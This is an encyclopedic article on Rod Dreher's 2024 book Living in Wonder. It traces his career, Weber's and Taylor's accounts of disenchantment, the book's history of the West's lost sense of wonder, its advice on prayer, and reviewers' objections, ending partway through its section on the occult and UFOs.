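# Rod Dreher's "Living in Wonder" (2024): its argument, its structure and the place of AI in it

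## Rod Dreher and the idea of disenchantment before 2024

*Living in Wonder: Finding Mystery and Meaning in a Secular Age* is a 2024 book by Rod Dreher, an American journalist and Eastern Orthodox Christian. Dreher argues that people in the West, including many churchgoers, have lost the sense that God is present in the world, and that they can recover it through Christian prayer, worship and attention. He also warns against seeking the supernatural by other means. Speaking to Oppenheimer (2024) in *American Demons*, he listed these as the occult, psychedelic drugs and technology.

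The Christian publisher Zondervan published *Living in Wonder* on 22 October 2024, according to NetGalley. Publishers Weekly's review lists it at 256 pages and $29.99. Hodder Faith published a 288-page edition two days later, according to Hachette India, whose blurb calls the book *Wonderworld*, apparently an earlier title.

Dreher calls the loss disenchantment and the recovery re-enchantment. Both terms come from a long debate in sociology and philosophy. The two thinkers who did most to shape that debate, Max Weber and Charles Taylor, made more limited claims than Dreher does.

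### Dreher as a writer

Dreher grew up in small-town Louisiana, in a Methodist family that seldom went to church. According to Deseret News, he began as a television critic at the *Washington Times* and was later a film critic at the *New York Post* and an editor at *National Review*. He became a Catholic in 1993. In the early 2000s he reported on the sexual abuse scandal in the Catholic Church, lost his faith in that church, and joined the Eastern Orthodox Church in 2006. He told Deseret News that he had learned "the insufficiency of a faith that is primarily intellectual and cerebral". *Living in Wonder* is largely an attempt to describe a faith that is not primarily intellectual.

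Dreher wrote a blog for *The American Conservative*, a political magazine, from the summer of 2011 until March 2023. In his farewell post, *The Years, Like The Oysters, Came By The Dozen* (2023), he promised a book on re-enchantment for the following year and directed readers to *Rod Dreher's Diary*, the newsletter he writes every weekday on Substack, a subscription platform. The newsletter had more than 20,000 subscribers when the book appeared. Dreher had moved to Budapest in 2022 to work at the Danube Institute, a conservative think tank funded by Viktor Orbán's government. In *What I Learned in Hungary*, Dreher (2026) attributes his later departure to Orbán's election defeat in April 2026, and the Danube Institute's *Rod Dreher on Five Wild Years in Hungary* (2026) gives his destination as Birmingham, Alabama.

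Two of Dreher's earlier books lead up to *Living in Wonder*. In *The Benedict Option* (2017) he adopted the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that the Enlightenment cut Western people off from tradition and put no binding morality in its place. He concluded that Christians should stop counting on politics and build communities and schools that could carry the faith through a hostile period, much as St Benedict's monasteries did after the fall of Rome. Writing in Christianity Today that year, he called this a "strategic withdrawal", though in The American Conservative's *Benedict Option FAQ* he denied wanting anyone to hide in a compound.

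*Live Not by Lies* (2020) came out of conversations with people who had lived under Soviet communism. Dreher argued that a "soft" totalitarianism was growing in the West. Penguin Random House's page for the book likens it to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel of control through comfort, more than to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The title is a phrase from the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The Law & Liberty reviewer summarises the book's advice as holding on to faith, truth, cultural memory, family and friends, and preparing to suffer.

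RealClearReligion's *Navigating Reenchantment* calls *Living in Wonder* the capstone of a trilogy on how to live as a Christian in a post-Christian world. On that reading, the first book is about the communities Christians need, the second about the pressure on them, and the third about the kind of faith that has to be alive inside them. This fits fairly well with Dreher's own account. He told Oppenheimer that the new book deals with the same collapse of a civilisation as the earlier ones, and that he now sees disenchantment as the main cause of that collapse. That would make much of what he had written about before a symptom of disenchantment.

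The tone is different, though. In *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (Christianity Today, 2024), the theologian Brad East found sex and politics mostly absent from the book. Katelyn Beaty, in *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery* (Religion News Service), still found traces of the culture war but agreed that the book is more inward.

### Weber: a world open to calculation

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic statement of disenchantment in *Science as a Vocation* (Weber, 1917), a lecture at the University of Munich. He was discussing the purpose of a scholar's working life, and he also asked what science and technology had changed for people who are not scientists.

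His answer, which circulates in English as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life*, begins by denying that modern people know more about the conditions of their own lives than people in tribal societies do. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the car in motion, and Weber bet that the economists in the hall would each explain differently how money comes to buy things. A tribal hunter knows far more about his tools. But the passenger is confident that he could find out how the streetcar works if he wanted to. He assumes that nothing mysterious is at work in the motor and that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". When Weber called the world disenchanted, he meant only that people now assume this and so rely on technical means instead of pleading with spirits or using magic on them.

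This is a claim about what people take for granted. An essay in Ethika Politika (2017) points out that Weber's German is in the subjunctive, which marks a reported opinion, so he is describing a belief in calculation without asserting that no incalculable forces exist. The English translation loses the subjunctive but keeps the phrase "knowledge or belief" just before, which supports the same reading. Weber also did not think that science had settled the larger questions. He called scientists who expected astronomy or chemistry to reveal the meaning of the world "big children", and he thought Tolstoy was plainly right that science does not tell anyone how to live.

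Dreher's definition goes further than Weber's. As East quotes it, disenchantment is "the evaporation of a sense of the supernatural within the world", together with a belief, which people may not admit to themselves, that this world is all there is. That belief comes close to materialism, the view that only physical things exist. Weber's streetcar passenger need not be a materialist. Weber says later in the same lecture that a believer can accept a scientific explanation of an event, where science has one, without being disloyal to the faith. So a person may trust calculation for every practical purpose and still pray. Dreher tends to assume that trusting calculation leads people to stop praying, which needs an argument that Weber does not supply.

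Weber also noticed that German students of his day craved religious experience as a release from intellect. But they were consciously examining the one region that intellect had left alone, and he thought this might well produce the opposite of what they wanted. His doubt also applies to anybody who deliberately tries to recover a sense of mystery, and Dreher seems aware of the problem. He told Deseret News that there is no formula for enchantment and compared it to learning to watch the right corner of the sky when a comet goes by.

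### Taylor: porous and buffered selves

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, thinks the change went deeper than opinion. Dreher's subtitle echoes the title of Taylor's long history of the subject, *A Secular Age* (2007). Taylor explained the book's best-known contrast in a short essay, *Buffered and porous selves*, published on The Immanent Frame.

In Taylor's account, people five hundred years ago had porous selves. They felt no firm boundary between the mind and the world outside. Spirits could get in, and so could the power or malice in physical objects. Modern Westerners have buffered selves. They place all meaning and purpose inside minds and see the world outside as made up of causes with no meaning of their own.

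His example is melancholy, an illness that the old medicine connected with black bile. A depressed modern person who is told that the trouble is body chemistry feels some relief, because the cause has nothing to do with how things really stand in his life and he can step back from the mood. The same news may do nothing for the porous person. For him black bile *is* melancholy, not an outside cause of it, so he has just learned that he is in the grip of the real thing. The two would also respond differently to a thunderstorm. Joseph Holmes, in Religion & Liberty Online's *Living in Wonder Enchants the Heart but Leaves the Mind Confused*, sums up disenchantment by remarking that people no longer see lightning as a display of God's wrath. The buffered person may be just as afraid of the lightning, but he doesn't take it as punishment for something he did.

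Taylor insists that this difference is one of experience, not theory. He takes the case of Celestine from the anthropologist Birgit Meyer. Celestine walked home with her mother and a stranger in a white gown, but her mother afterwards denied having seen him. The man turned out to be a spirit. That identification might be called a belief, since it came later and explained what had happened, but the man walking beside her was simply a fact of Celestine's world. Modern readers are quick to call such an experience "delusion" or "projection", which Taylor takes as a sign of how firm their own boundary has become.

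Taylor describes a change in the conditions of belief, and does not claim that people stopped believing in God. Belief in God was once axiomatic, as Beaty puts it in her Religion News Service review, and became one option among many. In a passage of *A Secular Age* quoted in a blog post by gcarkner (2013), Taylor finds "a whole gamut of positions" in Western society, from militant atheism to the most orthodox theism, each with its defenders. Believers and unbelievers alike feel the pull of the alternatives. A devout person today therefore believes in God knowing that sensible neighbours do not, and may well do so as a buffered self, for whom God is a conviction in the mind and the world outside is ordinary. Dreher has this kind of reader in mind when he says that many Christians live by a disenchanted picture of reality without realising it.

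Taylor gives Dreher some support about loss. He rejects what he calls the "subtraction story", in which modern people merely shed false beliefs, and says that they gave up a way of experiencing the world, which can be seen as an impoverishment. But they also gained, because the buffered self no longer fears demons and can order its own life. Taylor observes that people now go to films about the uncanny for a pleasant shiver, and that their peasant ancestors would have thought them insane, because nobody enjoys what truly terrifies them.

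Two further points in the essay count against a programme like Dreher's. Taylor holds that Christian reformers began disenchantment by condemning every use of spiritual power that did not go through God. Dreher also wants wonder without magic, so he has to explain why drawing that line again would not lead to disenchantment again. Taylor also doubts how much anyone can recover. The Romantic poets tried to re-enchant the world, but he judges that even Wordsworth and Rilke come nowhere near the experience of a porous self. The experience their verse offers is fragile, and open to doubt in a way that Celestine's stranger was not.

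### Sacramental ontology

In the lecture and the essay, Weber and Taylor describe people and don't try to settle whether there are any spirits for a porous self to be open to. Dreher does answer that question. He told Oppenheimer that the disenchanted view is "a false view of reality", and his reason is a theological idea called sacramental ontology.

An ontology is an account of what exists. A sacrament is a rite, such as baptism or communion, in which Christians believe God acts through ordinary water or bread. Sacramental ontology extends that idea to everything that exists, so that all of it takes part in God and points to God. East's Christianity Today review explains the term with a phrase from the psychologist Richard Beck, "All the world is a sign." Dreher draws the idea chiefly from the theologian Hans Boersma.

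Beck's phrase covers only half of the definition. Dreher also writes, in a line that *The Four Horsemen of New Theism* (Davis, 2026) quotes, that created things "participate in the life of God". A road sign points to a town but has no share in it. Sunlight on a wall is closer to what he means, because it points to the sun and is also the sun's own light. Frederica Mathewes-Green, an Orthodox writer and a friend of Dreher's, told Deseret News that Western Christians find the idea unfamiliar while the Orthodox take it for granted.

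East notes that a believer can act on it in a mild way or a strong one. The mild way is to use it as a lens and try to be mindful of God in a supermarket or a neighbour's garden. Dreher wants this, but he also wants the strong way, which is to hold that angels, demons and miraculous healings are at work now as they were in the Bible.

The doctrine also determines what Dreher means by re-enchantment, which he describes as "learning how to perceive what already exists". It doesn't require people to add anything to the world or to pretend. If sacramental ontology is true, the buffered self is mistaken about where meaning is, and prayer can help correct the mistake. If it is false, the same prayers train people to see something that isn't there, and those people would find it hard to tell which was happening. Taylor's history is consistent with either possibility.

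### Other calls for re-enchantment

Dreher was one of many writers on wonder and re-enchantment. Some of the recent books are secular. Religion News Service names Katherine May's *Enchantment*, which focuses on the natural world, and *Awe*, in which the psychologist Dacher Keltner offers eight pathways to the emotion. Among Christians, Holmes in Religion & Liberty Online points to Justin Brierley, who left an apologetics podcast to host one called *Re-Enchanting*, and to the author Aaron Renn's call for a "Protestant Re-enchantment". Davis groups Dreher with three other writers who blame the West's troubles on materialism, though their responses differ a good deal. The theologian David Bentley Hart argues in *All Things Are Full of Gods* that mind, not matter, is fundamental. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, makes a reasoned case for religion in *Believe* and advises newcomers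 to choose one of the large old faiths. Paul Kingsnorth, in *Against the Machine*, thinks that the West has already died. Dreher relies less on argument than Hart or Douthat and is more hopeful than Kingsnorth. Unlike the secular authors, he wants a church and a daily discipline as well as the feeling of wonder. Taylor expected some people to want the same. Many, he wrote in a passage that Beaty quotes, "are not satisfied with a momentary sense of wow!", and their search for something more leads them into the practices of the older forms of faith.

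## The 2024 book's main argument: how wonder was lost and how to recover it

Steve West's summary for Books At a Glance (2026) lists the eleven chapters of *Living in Wonder*. In the first three, "To See into the Life of Things", "Exile from the Enchanted Garden" and "Enchanted Mind, Enchanted Matter", Dreher describes a world full of spirit and explains how Western people stopped perceiving it. In *The Old Magic is Still About*, the Catholic blogger lessofatheory groups the fourth chapter, "Why Disenchantment Matters", with "The Dark Enchantment of the Occult" and "Aliens and the Sacred Machine" as the part on what people turn to instead of religion, though the fourth chapter's title fits equally well with the earlier explanation of how wonder was lost.

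Chapters 7 to 10 are about practice. "Attention and Prayer" and "Learning How to See" contain most of the advice, "Signs and Wonders" collects modern miracle stories, and "Three Prophets of the Real" profiles three writers and artists. In the last chapter, "The Urgency of the Mystical", Dreher returns to his own life and tells readers to seek God while they still can.

### How the West lost its sense of wonder

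Dreher starts from what he calls the medieval model, in which people accepted a sacramental ontology. In this view, a mountain, for example, had meaning before anybody thought about it. Dreher believes that Western people lost this view in stages and that theologians began the process.

Dreher starts with the scholastics, the university theologians of the medieval Latin Church, who he says began to separate nature from the supernatural. This separation, in his account, made it possible to imagine a world without God in it. In the fourteenth century William of Ockham and other nominalists argued that general terms such as "horse" are only names. On the older view, what all horses share reflects an idea in God's mind, so a person who studies horses learns something about God, but this no longer follows if "horse" is only a name. Dowler (2025), in *Book review* in the Church Times, describes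 nominalism as the first serious blow in Dreher's account. Descartes later divided mind from body, which made it easier to think of the body as a machine.

Dreher calls the Reformation "an engine of disenchantment" (quoted by the medievalist Sandra Miesel in Catholic World Report's *Rediscovering the Enchanted Universe*). Radical reformers closed monasteries, stripped images from churches and banned holy wells. Dreher draws on the historian Carlos Eire, who argues that Protestants redrew the line between religion and magic so that Catholic ritual counted as magic, and attributed Catholic miracles to the devil (quoted in Catholic Herald's *Rod Dreher's solution to our spiritual and theological crisis*, 2024).

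Science and capitalism followed. If things have no sacred value of their own, Dreher writes, the best way to measure their value is by "putting a price tag on them". He points out that the tallest buildings in Western cities were once cathedral spires and are now the towers of banks and corporations. The latest stage is the internet, which he calls "a vast disenchantment machine". He thinks it destroys people's ability to focus, which they need to perceive God at all, and encourages them to think they can invent themselves.

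Dreher, borrowing from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, sums up modernity as "humankind exchanging meaning for power". He grants that the power was real and that medicine, markets and the vote improved countless lives. His reply, according to East in Christianity Today, is Jesus's question about what good it does to gain the whole world and forfeit one's soul. That will persuade readers who already believe they have a soul. Holmes raises a more practical objection in Religion & Liberty Online, that Dreher wants to keep what analytic reasoning produced and recover the outlook it displaced, but never explains how to do both.

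The philosopher Francis Beckwith, in a review he excerpts on Patheos, calls the book's history "the familiar story of Western disenchantment", and a reviewer in Commonweal had already called the shorter version in *The Benedict Option* a "just-so story". The order of events, from Ockham to Luther to the factories, doesn't show that one led to the next. Miesel, who admires the book, thinks church history is its weakest area. She says that Dreher seems not to know much about popular Catholicism, and that intellectuals set religious agendas but don't automatically determine how ordinary people live their faith. A villager who prayed at a saint's shrine in 1500, for example, had probably never heard of nominalism.

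Sebastian Morello makes a more damaging objection in *A Christian Call to Re-Enchant the World*, published in The European Conservative. Dreher writes that Christians made no sharp distinction between natural and supernatural until the Latin Church introduced one. Morello calls this "simply untrue", and cites Marcus Plested's research to argue that many Greek theologians accepted Thomas Aquinas's account of the distinction before Constantinople fell. If he is right, the distinction was also accepted in the churches that Dreher credits with preserving the sense of mystery, so it can't explain the loss of that sense by itself.

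Capitalism is also harder to fit into an account of disenchantment than Dreher suggests. Eugene McCarraher, whose history of capitalism Commonweal reviewed, denies that disenchantment produced capitalism. Dreher partly agrees when he says that tall buildings reveal "who and what we worship", since people who worship money are not obviously disenchanted.

Dreher does not blame any one cause, and his description of the result doesn't depend on every stage of his history being right. A reader could leave Ockham out of that history and still agree with Taylor that people once experienced a world full of spirits and mostly no longer do.

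### Analytic thinking and what it costs

Dreher also takes a psychological explanation from the British psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the left hemisphere of the brain specialises in analysis and the right in seeing things whole, and that Western culture has come to rely too heavily on the left. Dreher concludes that science and mathematics have crowded out poetry, art and religion as ways of knowing. "The left brain is intelligent", he writes, "but it is not wise." He wants to keep analysis but end its supremacy. In *Fighting For The Real*, Dreher says he hopes *Living in Wonder* will lead readers to McGilchrist's work.

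The neuroscience supports less of this argument than it seems to. Even if the brain's hemispheres do attend to the world differently, that would imply only that people who rely on one of them miss something, not that they miss God.

Holmes makes the strongest objection, that Dreher gives no rule for when to trust intuition and when to demand evidence. Astrologers and witches also see meaning in coincidences, and the practices that help a Christian feel God's presence also help them feel that their own beliefs are true. Holmes also doubts Dreher's account of how wonder was lost, and asks how many people prefer doing maths to watching films.

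Dreher came closer to a rule when he told Oppenheimer that he questions any apparently spiritual experience at first, because believing a false one is riskier than rejecting a true one. He also said he had been certain that the Iraq War was just, and later recognised that he had wanted revenge for the attacks of 11 September 2001. His certainty is a good example of a conviction mistaken for insight. But he still relies partly on intuition to judge such claims. When Oppenheimer asked how he decides whose supernatural stories to believe, he answered that "a lot of it is intuition".

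Dreher says, "Living in disenchantment is killing us and destroying our civilization." As Holmes explains the reasoning, once people treat the material world as mere stuff, their work and relationships, which take place in it, come to feel meaningless too. They put less effort into both, grow lonely, and can no longer keep up the institutions they share. East's summary of the damage includes anxiety, addiction, deaths of despair and falling rates of marriage, childbirth and churchgoing.

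Holmes accepts that people and societies fall apart when life has no meaning for them, and that seems right. It is much less clear that disenchantment is the main cause of the troubles East lists. Dreher told the National Catholic Register that the West has been disenchanting the world for 500 years, but several of those troubles have grown mainly in recent decades. The internet fits that timing better, and the more of the damage it explains, the less we can attribute to Ockham and Luther.

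### Attention, prayer and beauty

Dreher told Lincoln Brown in a PJ Media interview that he doesn't like the word "enchantment" because it "sounds kind of cheap". By it he means learning to see what is already in the world. His example is holy water. He writes that a priest who blesses water adds nothing to it, but makes it more fully what it already is, "a carrier of God's grace". Morello objects that Christians believe in a fallen world that needs grace from outside to heal it, and Dreher's wording does leave little room for that idea.

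Dreher begins with attention because, if God is already present, whatever keeps people from perceiving him must lie in them. He says in PJ Media's *A Conversation with Rod Dreher on Living in Wonder, Part 3* (2024) that the way people attend to the world affects what appears real to them, an idea he finds in McGilchrist and in the philosopher Matthew Crawford. In *Ready for Weirdness*, his review of the book for First Things, Crawford adds the moral point that because people's attention is limited, they choose what to value when they choose what to attend to.

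Dreher adds the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's claim that people feel in tune with the world only when they stop trying to control it. He also uses the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on "flow", the absorption that climbers and dancers experience. Social media and computer games can absorb people too, but Morello calls this counterfeit flow because it doesn't involve the body.

Dreher considers prayer the best way to train attention. He most recommends the Jesus Prayer, a single sentence in which the speaker calls on Christ as "Son of the living God" and asks for mercy as a sinner. The person praying says it once for each knot on a rope and, as Kirkus Reviews notes, in time with the breath. The repetition is meant to quiet the mind's chatter. Dreher finds the practice difficult, and admits in The American Conservative's *Meditation & The Jesus Prayer* that he can't stand being alone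 with his thoughts and always has to be reading something.

Orthodox worship involves the body through incense, chanting and bowing, and ties the worshipper to other people. Dreher contrasts this with Katherine May, who writes in *Enchantment* that she would like a congregation, but one that lets her turn up unreliably and never get fully involved. He thinks people who keep that much control will not find what she is looking for. Muehlenberg's *Dreher, God and Wonder* quotes his warning that repentance begins with "the sacrifice of control" and that nothing counts as enchantment unless it changes a person's life.

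Beauty matters because it can reach people who have no interest in prayer. Dreher was a 17-year-old agnostic on a coach tour with elderly Americans when he walked into Chartres Cathedral. He told Brown that he knew then that God was real and wanted him. He left searching but not yet a Christian, and converted only years later, after interviewing an old priest who wept as he described two miracles.

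He doesn't expect such moments to last. Most of the time, he writes, people can only live within a framework that keeps them open and steady until the next one. Those who can't bear the wait become shallow aesthetes "chasing thrills". This partly answers Weber's doubt about people who deliberately pursue religious experience, since the discipline is supposed to be worth keeping even when no experience comes.

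### Miracles and the 2012 recovery

Dreher uses miracle stories to argue against materialism. A single genuine miracle would refute it, so only one of his stories needs to be true. He also hopes that readers who accept an extraordinary event will start to notice God in ordinary ones. Finally, he thinks miracles persuade people, and Word on Fire's *Rod Dreher Examines Our Need for Wonder and Works* (2024) reports that most early converts to Christianity had witnessed signs and had not been won over by theological discussion.

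Dreher told Oppenheimer that people he knew had vouched for most of his witnesses and that he left out stories he didn't find believable. He admitted that he is probably wrong about some of those he kept. He already believed such things happen when he selected the stories, so their number is weaker evidence than it might be. East, who has no trouble believing the stories, says only that they are possible, not that they all occurred.

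One of the stories is Dreher's own. As Beaty retells it in Religion News Service, he recovered in 2012 from chronic Epstein-Barr, the virus that usually causes mononucleosis (glandular fever), after a priest told him to say the Jesus Prayer 500 times a day. According to Morello, the prayers took an hour a day. In *Of Tick Bites, Myth, And Prophecy*, published in The American Conservative in 2021, Dreher recalls a positive test and sleeping four to six hours a day in addition to his night's sleep.

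Dreher's other accounts are more complicated. The 2021 article dates the first symptoms to 2010, and he told Oppenheimer that he was ill for more than three years, so 2012 seems more likely to be when he began the prayers than when he recovered. In *The Hard, Healing Experience of Faith*, which he wrote for The American Conservative while editing his book on Dante, he credited the prayer rule together with a year or more of confession, fasting, the weekly liturgy, a therapist and Dante. His rheumatologist had blamed anxiety about his family. In 2021 Dreher wrote that he got over the illness once he could handle that stress, and that a lot of stress could still bring it back for a few weeks.

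The prayer plausibly helped. An hour of quiet repetition could well calm an anxious man, and if anxiety was keeping him ill, calm would help him recover. It is impossible to say how much it helped, because he changed several things at once and the illness might have faded anyway.

The recovery is also poor evidence that God healed him. A materialist would expect the same hour of repetition to reduce stress, so the outcome is expected on either view. Dreher could reply that God works through ordinary causes such as a calmer mind, and sacramental ontology allows for that. But then the story only illustrates a belief he holds for other reasons. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that a restless, bookish person can keep up this discipline and feel the benefit.

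### Three "prophets" and a warning about experience

The three "prophets" of chapter 10 are Martin Shaw, Paul Kingsnorth and Jonathan Pageau, all converts to Orthodoxy, and Dreher includes a short interview with each. Shaw, an English writer on myth, wants people to recover the mythic side of life and to accept suffering as a way to wisdom, which he calls "the Way of Ashes". Kingsnorth, an English writer living in Ireland, finds God in wild nature and sees modern technological society as a "Machine" that destroys limits. He advises keeping Christianity "simple, and wild, and ascetic, and beautiful, and loving". Pageau, an icon carver in Canada, teaches that everything visible is a symbol of something unseen. He spreads this message through social media, which is in some tension with Dreher's view of the internet.

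The chapter makes the programme more concrete by showing the different ways the three men live by it. Its epigraph comes from the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, who predicted that the devout Christian of the future would be a mystic or "cease to be anything at all".

On page 259 of 261, by lessofatheory's count, Dreher adds the condition that "mystical experience alone cannot suffice". He says Christians must interpret it by Scripture and authoritative church teaching, and he criticises charismatic Christians who treat experience as an authority in itself. This is the nearest he comes to the rule that Holmes asked for. Under it, a believer should reject a vision that contradicts doctrine. The rule is useful inside a church, but an outsider can't use it to decide which church's teaching has authority, and Orthodox, Catholics and Protestants disagree about that.

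### Admirers and critics

East and Crawford, two of the book's warmest reviewers, admire different things in it. East, who is not Orthodox and doesn't plan to convert, thinks Dreher is right about enchantment in general. He is impressed that Dreher tells a story of decline without despairing, and ends by suggesting that readers try Dreher's advice.

Crawford calls the diagnosis "theologically serious" and "psychologically sophisticated". He compares Dreher to the philosopher William James, who also suffered from depression and thought that the science of his day excluded whatever it couldn't explain. In Crawford's reading, Dreher's central point is that love lies at the root of everything, so life is worth living. Crawford thinks the book can powerfully affect even agnostics. Both reviewers value the book's account of how to live, and their praise doesn't depend much on its history. Even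 the reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, who disputes much of the book, reports praying more after reading it.

Beaty objects to the place of Orthodoxy in the book because she thinks it naive to suppose that other churches went through the Enlightenment while the Orthodox remained as they were in the year 650. Young American men are discovering Orthodoxy through modern media such as videos and podcasts. Holmes adds that Dreher blames Western Christianity for the West's evils but doesn't hold Orthodoxy responsible for what happened in Orthodox countries, such as Soviet communism.

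Dreher says in PJ Media that the book is "not a book of proselytization" and that he wrote it for ordinary Christians. He told the National Catholic Register that most Orthodox, like most Catholics, do not live by the sacramental view their churches preserve. So he can concede that Orthodox people are modern and still claim that their tradition kept practices others dropped. Beaty's point still applies to any reader who hopes to escape modernity by converting, because a convert chooses one option among many, as Taylor says modern believers do.

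Protestant reviewers object to Dreher's treatment of the Reformation. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer cites the historian Patrick Collinson, who called the Reformation "an episode of re-Christianization". The reviewer also says that Dreher caricatures Protestant prayer, makes little use of Scripture, and largely ignores charismatics and Pentecostals when he calls Protestantism disenchanted. Dreher learns from charismatics in the chapter on prayer, as lessofatheory notes, but they don't seem to have changed his historical account.

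Dreher told Brown that he did not want people to think he was "blaming the Reformation itself". He cited Michael Allen Gillespie's *The Theological Origins of Modernity* for the view that the theological changes were in place before Luther. But in the same answer he called the Reformation a radical leap away from the truth, so he still blames it, though not it alone. Collinson and Dreher could both be right, since the reformers may have made many people more seriously Christian while leaving them fewer holy places and objects. Taylor's account of Christian reform suggests something similar.

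The last dispute is about rational apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. lessofatheory, who came to faith partly through intellectual questions, sees a "borderline rejection" of it in the book and points out that St Paul debated philosophers as well as having visions. Dreher told Brown that apologetics will "never be useless" but works less well now, because people can hear an airtight argument and shrug. He agrees with Pope Benedict XVI that the Church's best arguments today are its art and its saints, which make people curious enough to listen to its other arguments. In his own case, he says, the rational arguments "were there all along", but he didn't give them a fair hearing until he had visited Chartres and met the old priest.

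That is a reasonable account of what moves people, but it doesn't settle what should convince them. Dreher believes that other spiritual paths also offer powerful experiences, but that they mislead. Someone drawn to more than one path needs reasons to choose between them. Crawford's own conversion suggests that experience and reason need not compete. He writes that it came suddenly but followed "a slow process of being rationally compelled to it".

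## Occult practices, UFOs and AI in the book

In the podcast interview *Living in Wonder with Rod Dreher* (Life & Faith, 2025), Dreher said his first publisher did not want the book to include the dark side of the supernatural. He wanted to include it because "you can't have enchantment that's only selective". He thinks that if angels are real, so are demons, and that people who seek wonder may meet the wrong spirits. He discusses that danger mainly in chapter 5, "The Dark Enchantment of the Occult", and chapter 6, "Aliens and the Sacred Machine".

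### Dark and false enchantment

Dreher uses "dark enchantment" to mean the occult, such as witchcraft and ritual magic, which he thinks brings people into contact with demons. He uses "false enchantment" to mean non-Christian routes to spiritual experience, such as psychedelic drugs and technology, which he thinks mislead people. He doesn't keep the two strictly separate. He told Oppenheimer that the occult was a false form of enchantment, and Beaty, in Religion News Service, lists psychedelics alongside tarot cards and witchcraft as forms of dark enchantment.

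The overlap fits Dreher's claim that people who seek enchantment outside Christianity "will inevitably be drawn into the demonic", which the pagan writer John Beckett quotes in *Rod Dreher, Re-enchantment, and Bad Metaphysics* on Patheos. If he is right, even a harmless-looking practice is dangerous because it is a step towards the occult.

Psychedelic drugs are a test of that claim. According to Crawford's review in First Things, Dreher objects that they offer a shortcut to the sacred without the discipline of a religious life. He also thinks they make the self more porous, in Taylor's sense, and that people who take them can't choose what comes in. Yet he admits that an LSD trip when he was young first opened him to the experience of God. He could reply that God sometimes uses a bad method, but then "inevitably" is too strong. Crawford, who converted about six months after taking a related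 drug, accepts the warning because of the many reports of bad trips. Those reports are good evidence that the drugs can do harm, but not that anything entered from outside.

Dreher relies heavily on exorcists, clergy who perform rites to drive out demons, for evidence that spirits do get in. He told the National Catholic Register that he had become friends with several and had "seen the demonic in action". He recommended the work of the late Gabriele Amorth and of Carlos Martins, an American priest with a popular podcast. In Catholic World Report, Miesel says Dreher also interviews a possessed woman and a young scholar who once practised the sexual magic of the English occultist Aleister Crowley. One former demon-worshipper in the book, apparently the same scholar, advises clergy to read much more about the occult, but not so much that it demoralises them.

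Holmes notes in Religion & Liberty Online that the exorcists check for natural explanations before they assume possession. Dreher told Oppenheimer that possession is very rare, and that demons seldom cause mental illness but more often attach themselves to psychological wounds that people already have. This caution counts in the exorcists' favour, but it also makes their testimony harder to check, since a demon that merely worsened a wound would leave much the same signs as the wound itself. Even when an exorcist has ruled out every illness he knows of, he has not shown that a demon is responsible.

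Beaty quotes an exorcist who says that the media, big corporations, politicians and the government support the occult, a claim that goes well beyond what an exorcist could observe. She thinks parts of the book "veer conspiratorial". Dreher writes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that witchcraft and paganism "typically track with progressive political commitments". That may be true of the people who practise them, but it has no bearing on whether demons are involved. Miesel gives a more ordinary reason for the occult's appeal, which is that its rituals seem to work for people whose Christian prayers did not produce results on command.

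Beckett would recommend about 80 per cent of the book, the history and the advice on prayer, to Christian and pagan friends alike. He doesn't dispute that the people in Dreher's stories had the experiences they describe, but he objects to Dreher's interpretation of them. Dreher writes that in spiritual warfare "there is no neutral ground", and Beckett fears that readers who believe this will treat neighbours of other religions as servants of the devil. He thinks this could lead to another Satanic Panic like that of the 1980s, when unfounded accusations of ritual abuse spread through the United States. He adds that Christians stopped burning supposed witches at about the time Christianity became disenchanted. Taylor also counted freedom from the fear of demons as a gain, and Dreher needs to explain how his readers could take demons seriously again without reviving the fear of witches.

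Beckett's best argument uses Dreher's evidence. Dreher cites the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who found that evangelical prayer practices change people and make God feel real to them, and acknowledges that she saw the same techniques work among pagans. Beckett concludes that either God lets the devil imitate him perfectly or there are other gods of much the same kind. He leaves out a third possibility, that the techniques work on the human mind whether or not a god or spirit hears them. Luhrmann wrote her early study of British witches from that materialist viewpoint, as Beckett says. Her findings are therefore awkward for both men. Dreher cannot use them to tell God's presence from a demon's by how it feels, so he has to rely on church doctrine.

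### The UFO argument

On the first page, Dreher introduces a Christian lawyer who saw a UFO hovering over a field and is now, years later, "sorting things out with an exorcist" (quoted by lessofatheory). Miesel explains that the lawyer's strange encounters seemed at first to involve extraterrestrials but turned out, in Dreher's telling, to be demonic. In chapter 6, Dreher argues that UFOs in general are demonic.

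Dreher told the National Catholic Register that he had not taken UFOs seriously until about a year before the book appeared, when a Catholic journalist he respected recommended some reading. He was astonished that senior people in the American military and national security services, and many of the technology elite in Silicon Valley, took them seriously. From this he concluded that there was something real to explain.

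Official interest is weaker evidence than Dreher suggests. James Gallant writes in *Angels of the singularity* that American officials prefer to explain the sightings as clutter, such as birds, balloons and plastic bags, or as atmospheric effects. A government also has good reason to investigate objects in its airspace before it knows what they are.

Dreher then denies that the visitors come from other planets. He draws on Jacques Vallée, a French astronomer and information scientist whose *Passport to Magonia* compares modern UFO reports with religious visions and older stories about fairies. Because of the similarities, Vallée thought one phenomenon might lie behind all of them. If people met these beings long before anyone imagined spacecraft, the spacecraft may be only how modern people perceive them.

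Diana Walsh Pasulka, a Catholic professor of religious studies, reached a similar view from church archives. Dreher's 2023 interview with her, *UFOs and Aliens Are (Probably) Not What You Think*, appeared in The European Conservative. While studying the doctrine of Purgatory, she had read records from about 1300 to 1880 and found many reports of orbs and discs in the sky, which witnesses often took for souls who needed prayers. She later heard people at a UFO conference describe similar experiences. At first she thought that each age was interpreting odd sights through its own ideas, but she came to believe that something really was happening to these people.

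Neither Vallée nor Pasulka concludes that the visitors are demons. Pasulka told Dreher that the most sophisticated researchers don't draw conclusions about what the phenomenon is. She also said her research had left her "very disturbed", because much in the experiences was unsavoury or worse. Vallée had recommended a scholarly book about Satan to her, but she explained that he meant it as an example of how to treat such a subject without sensationalism.

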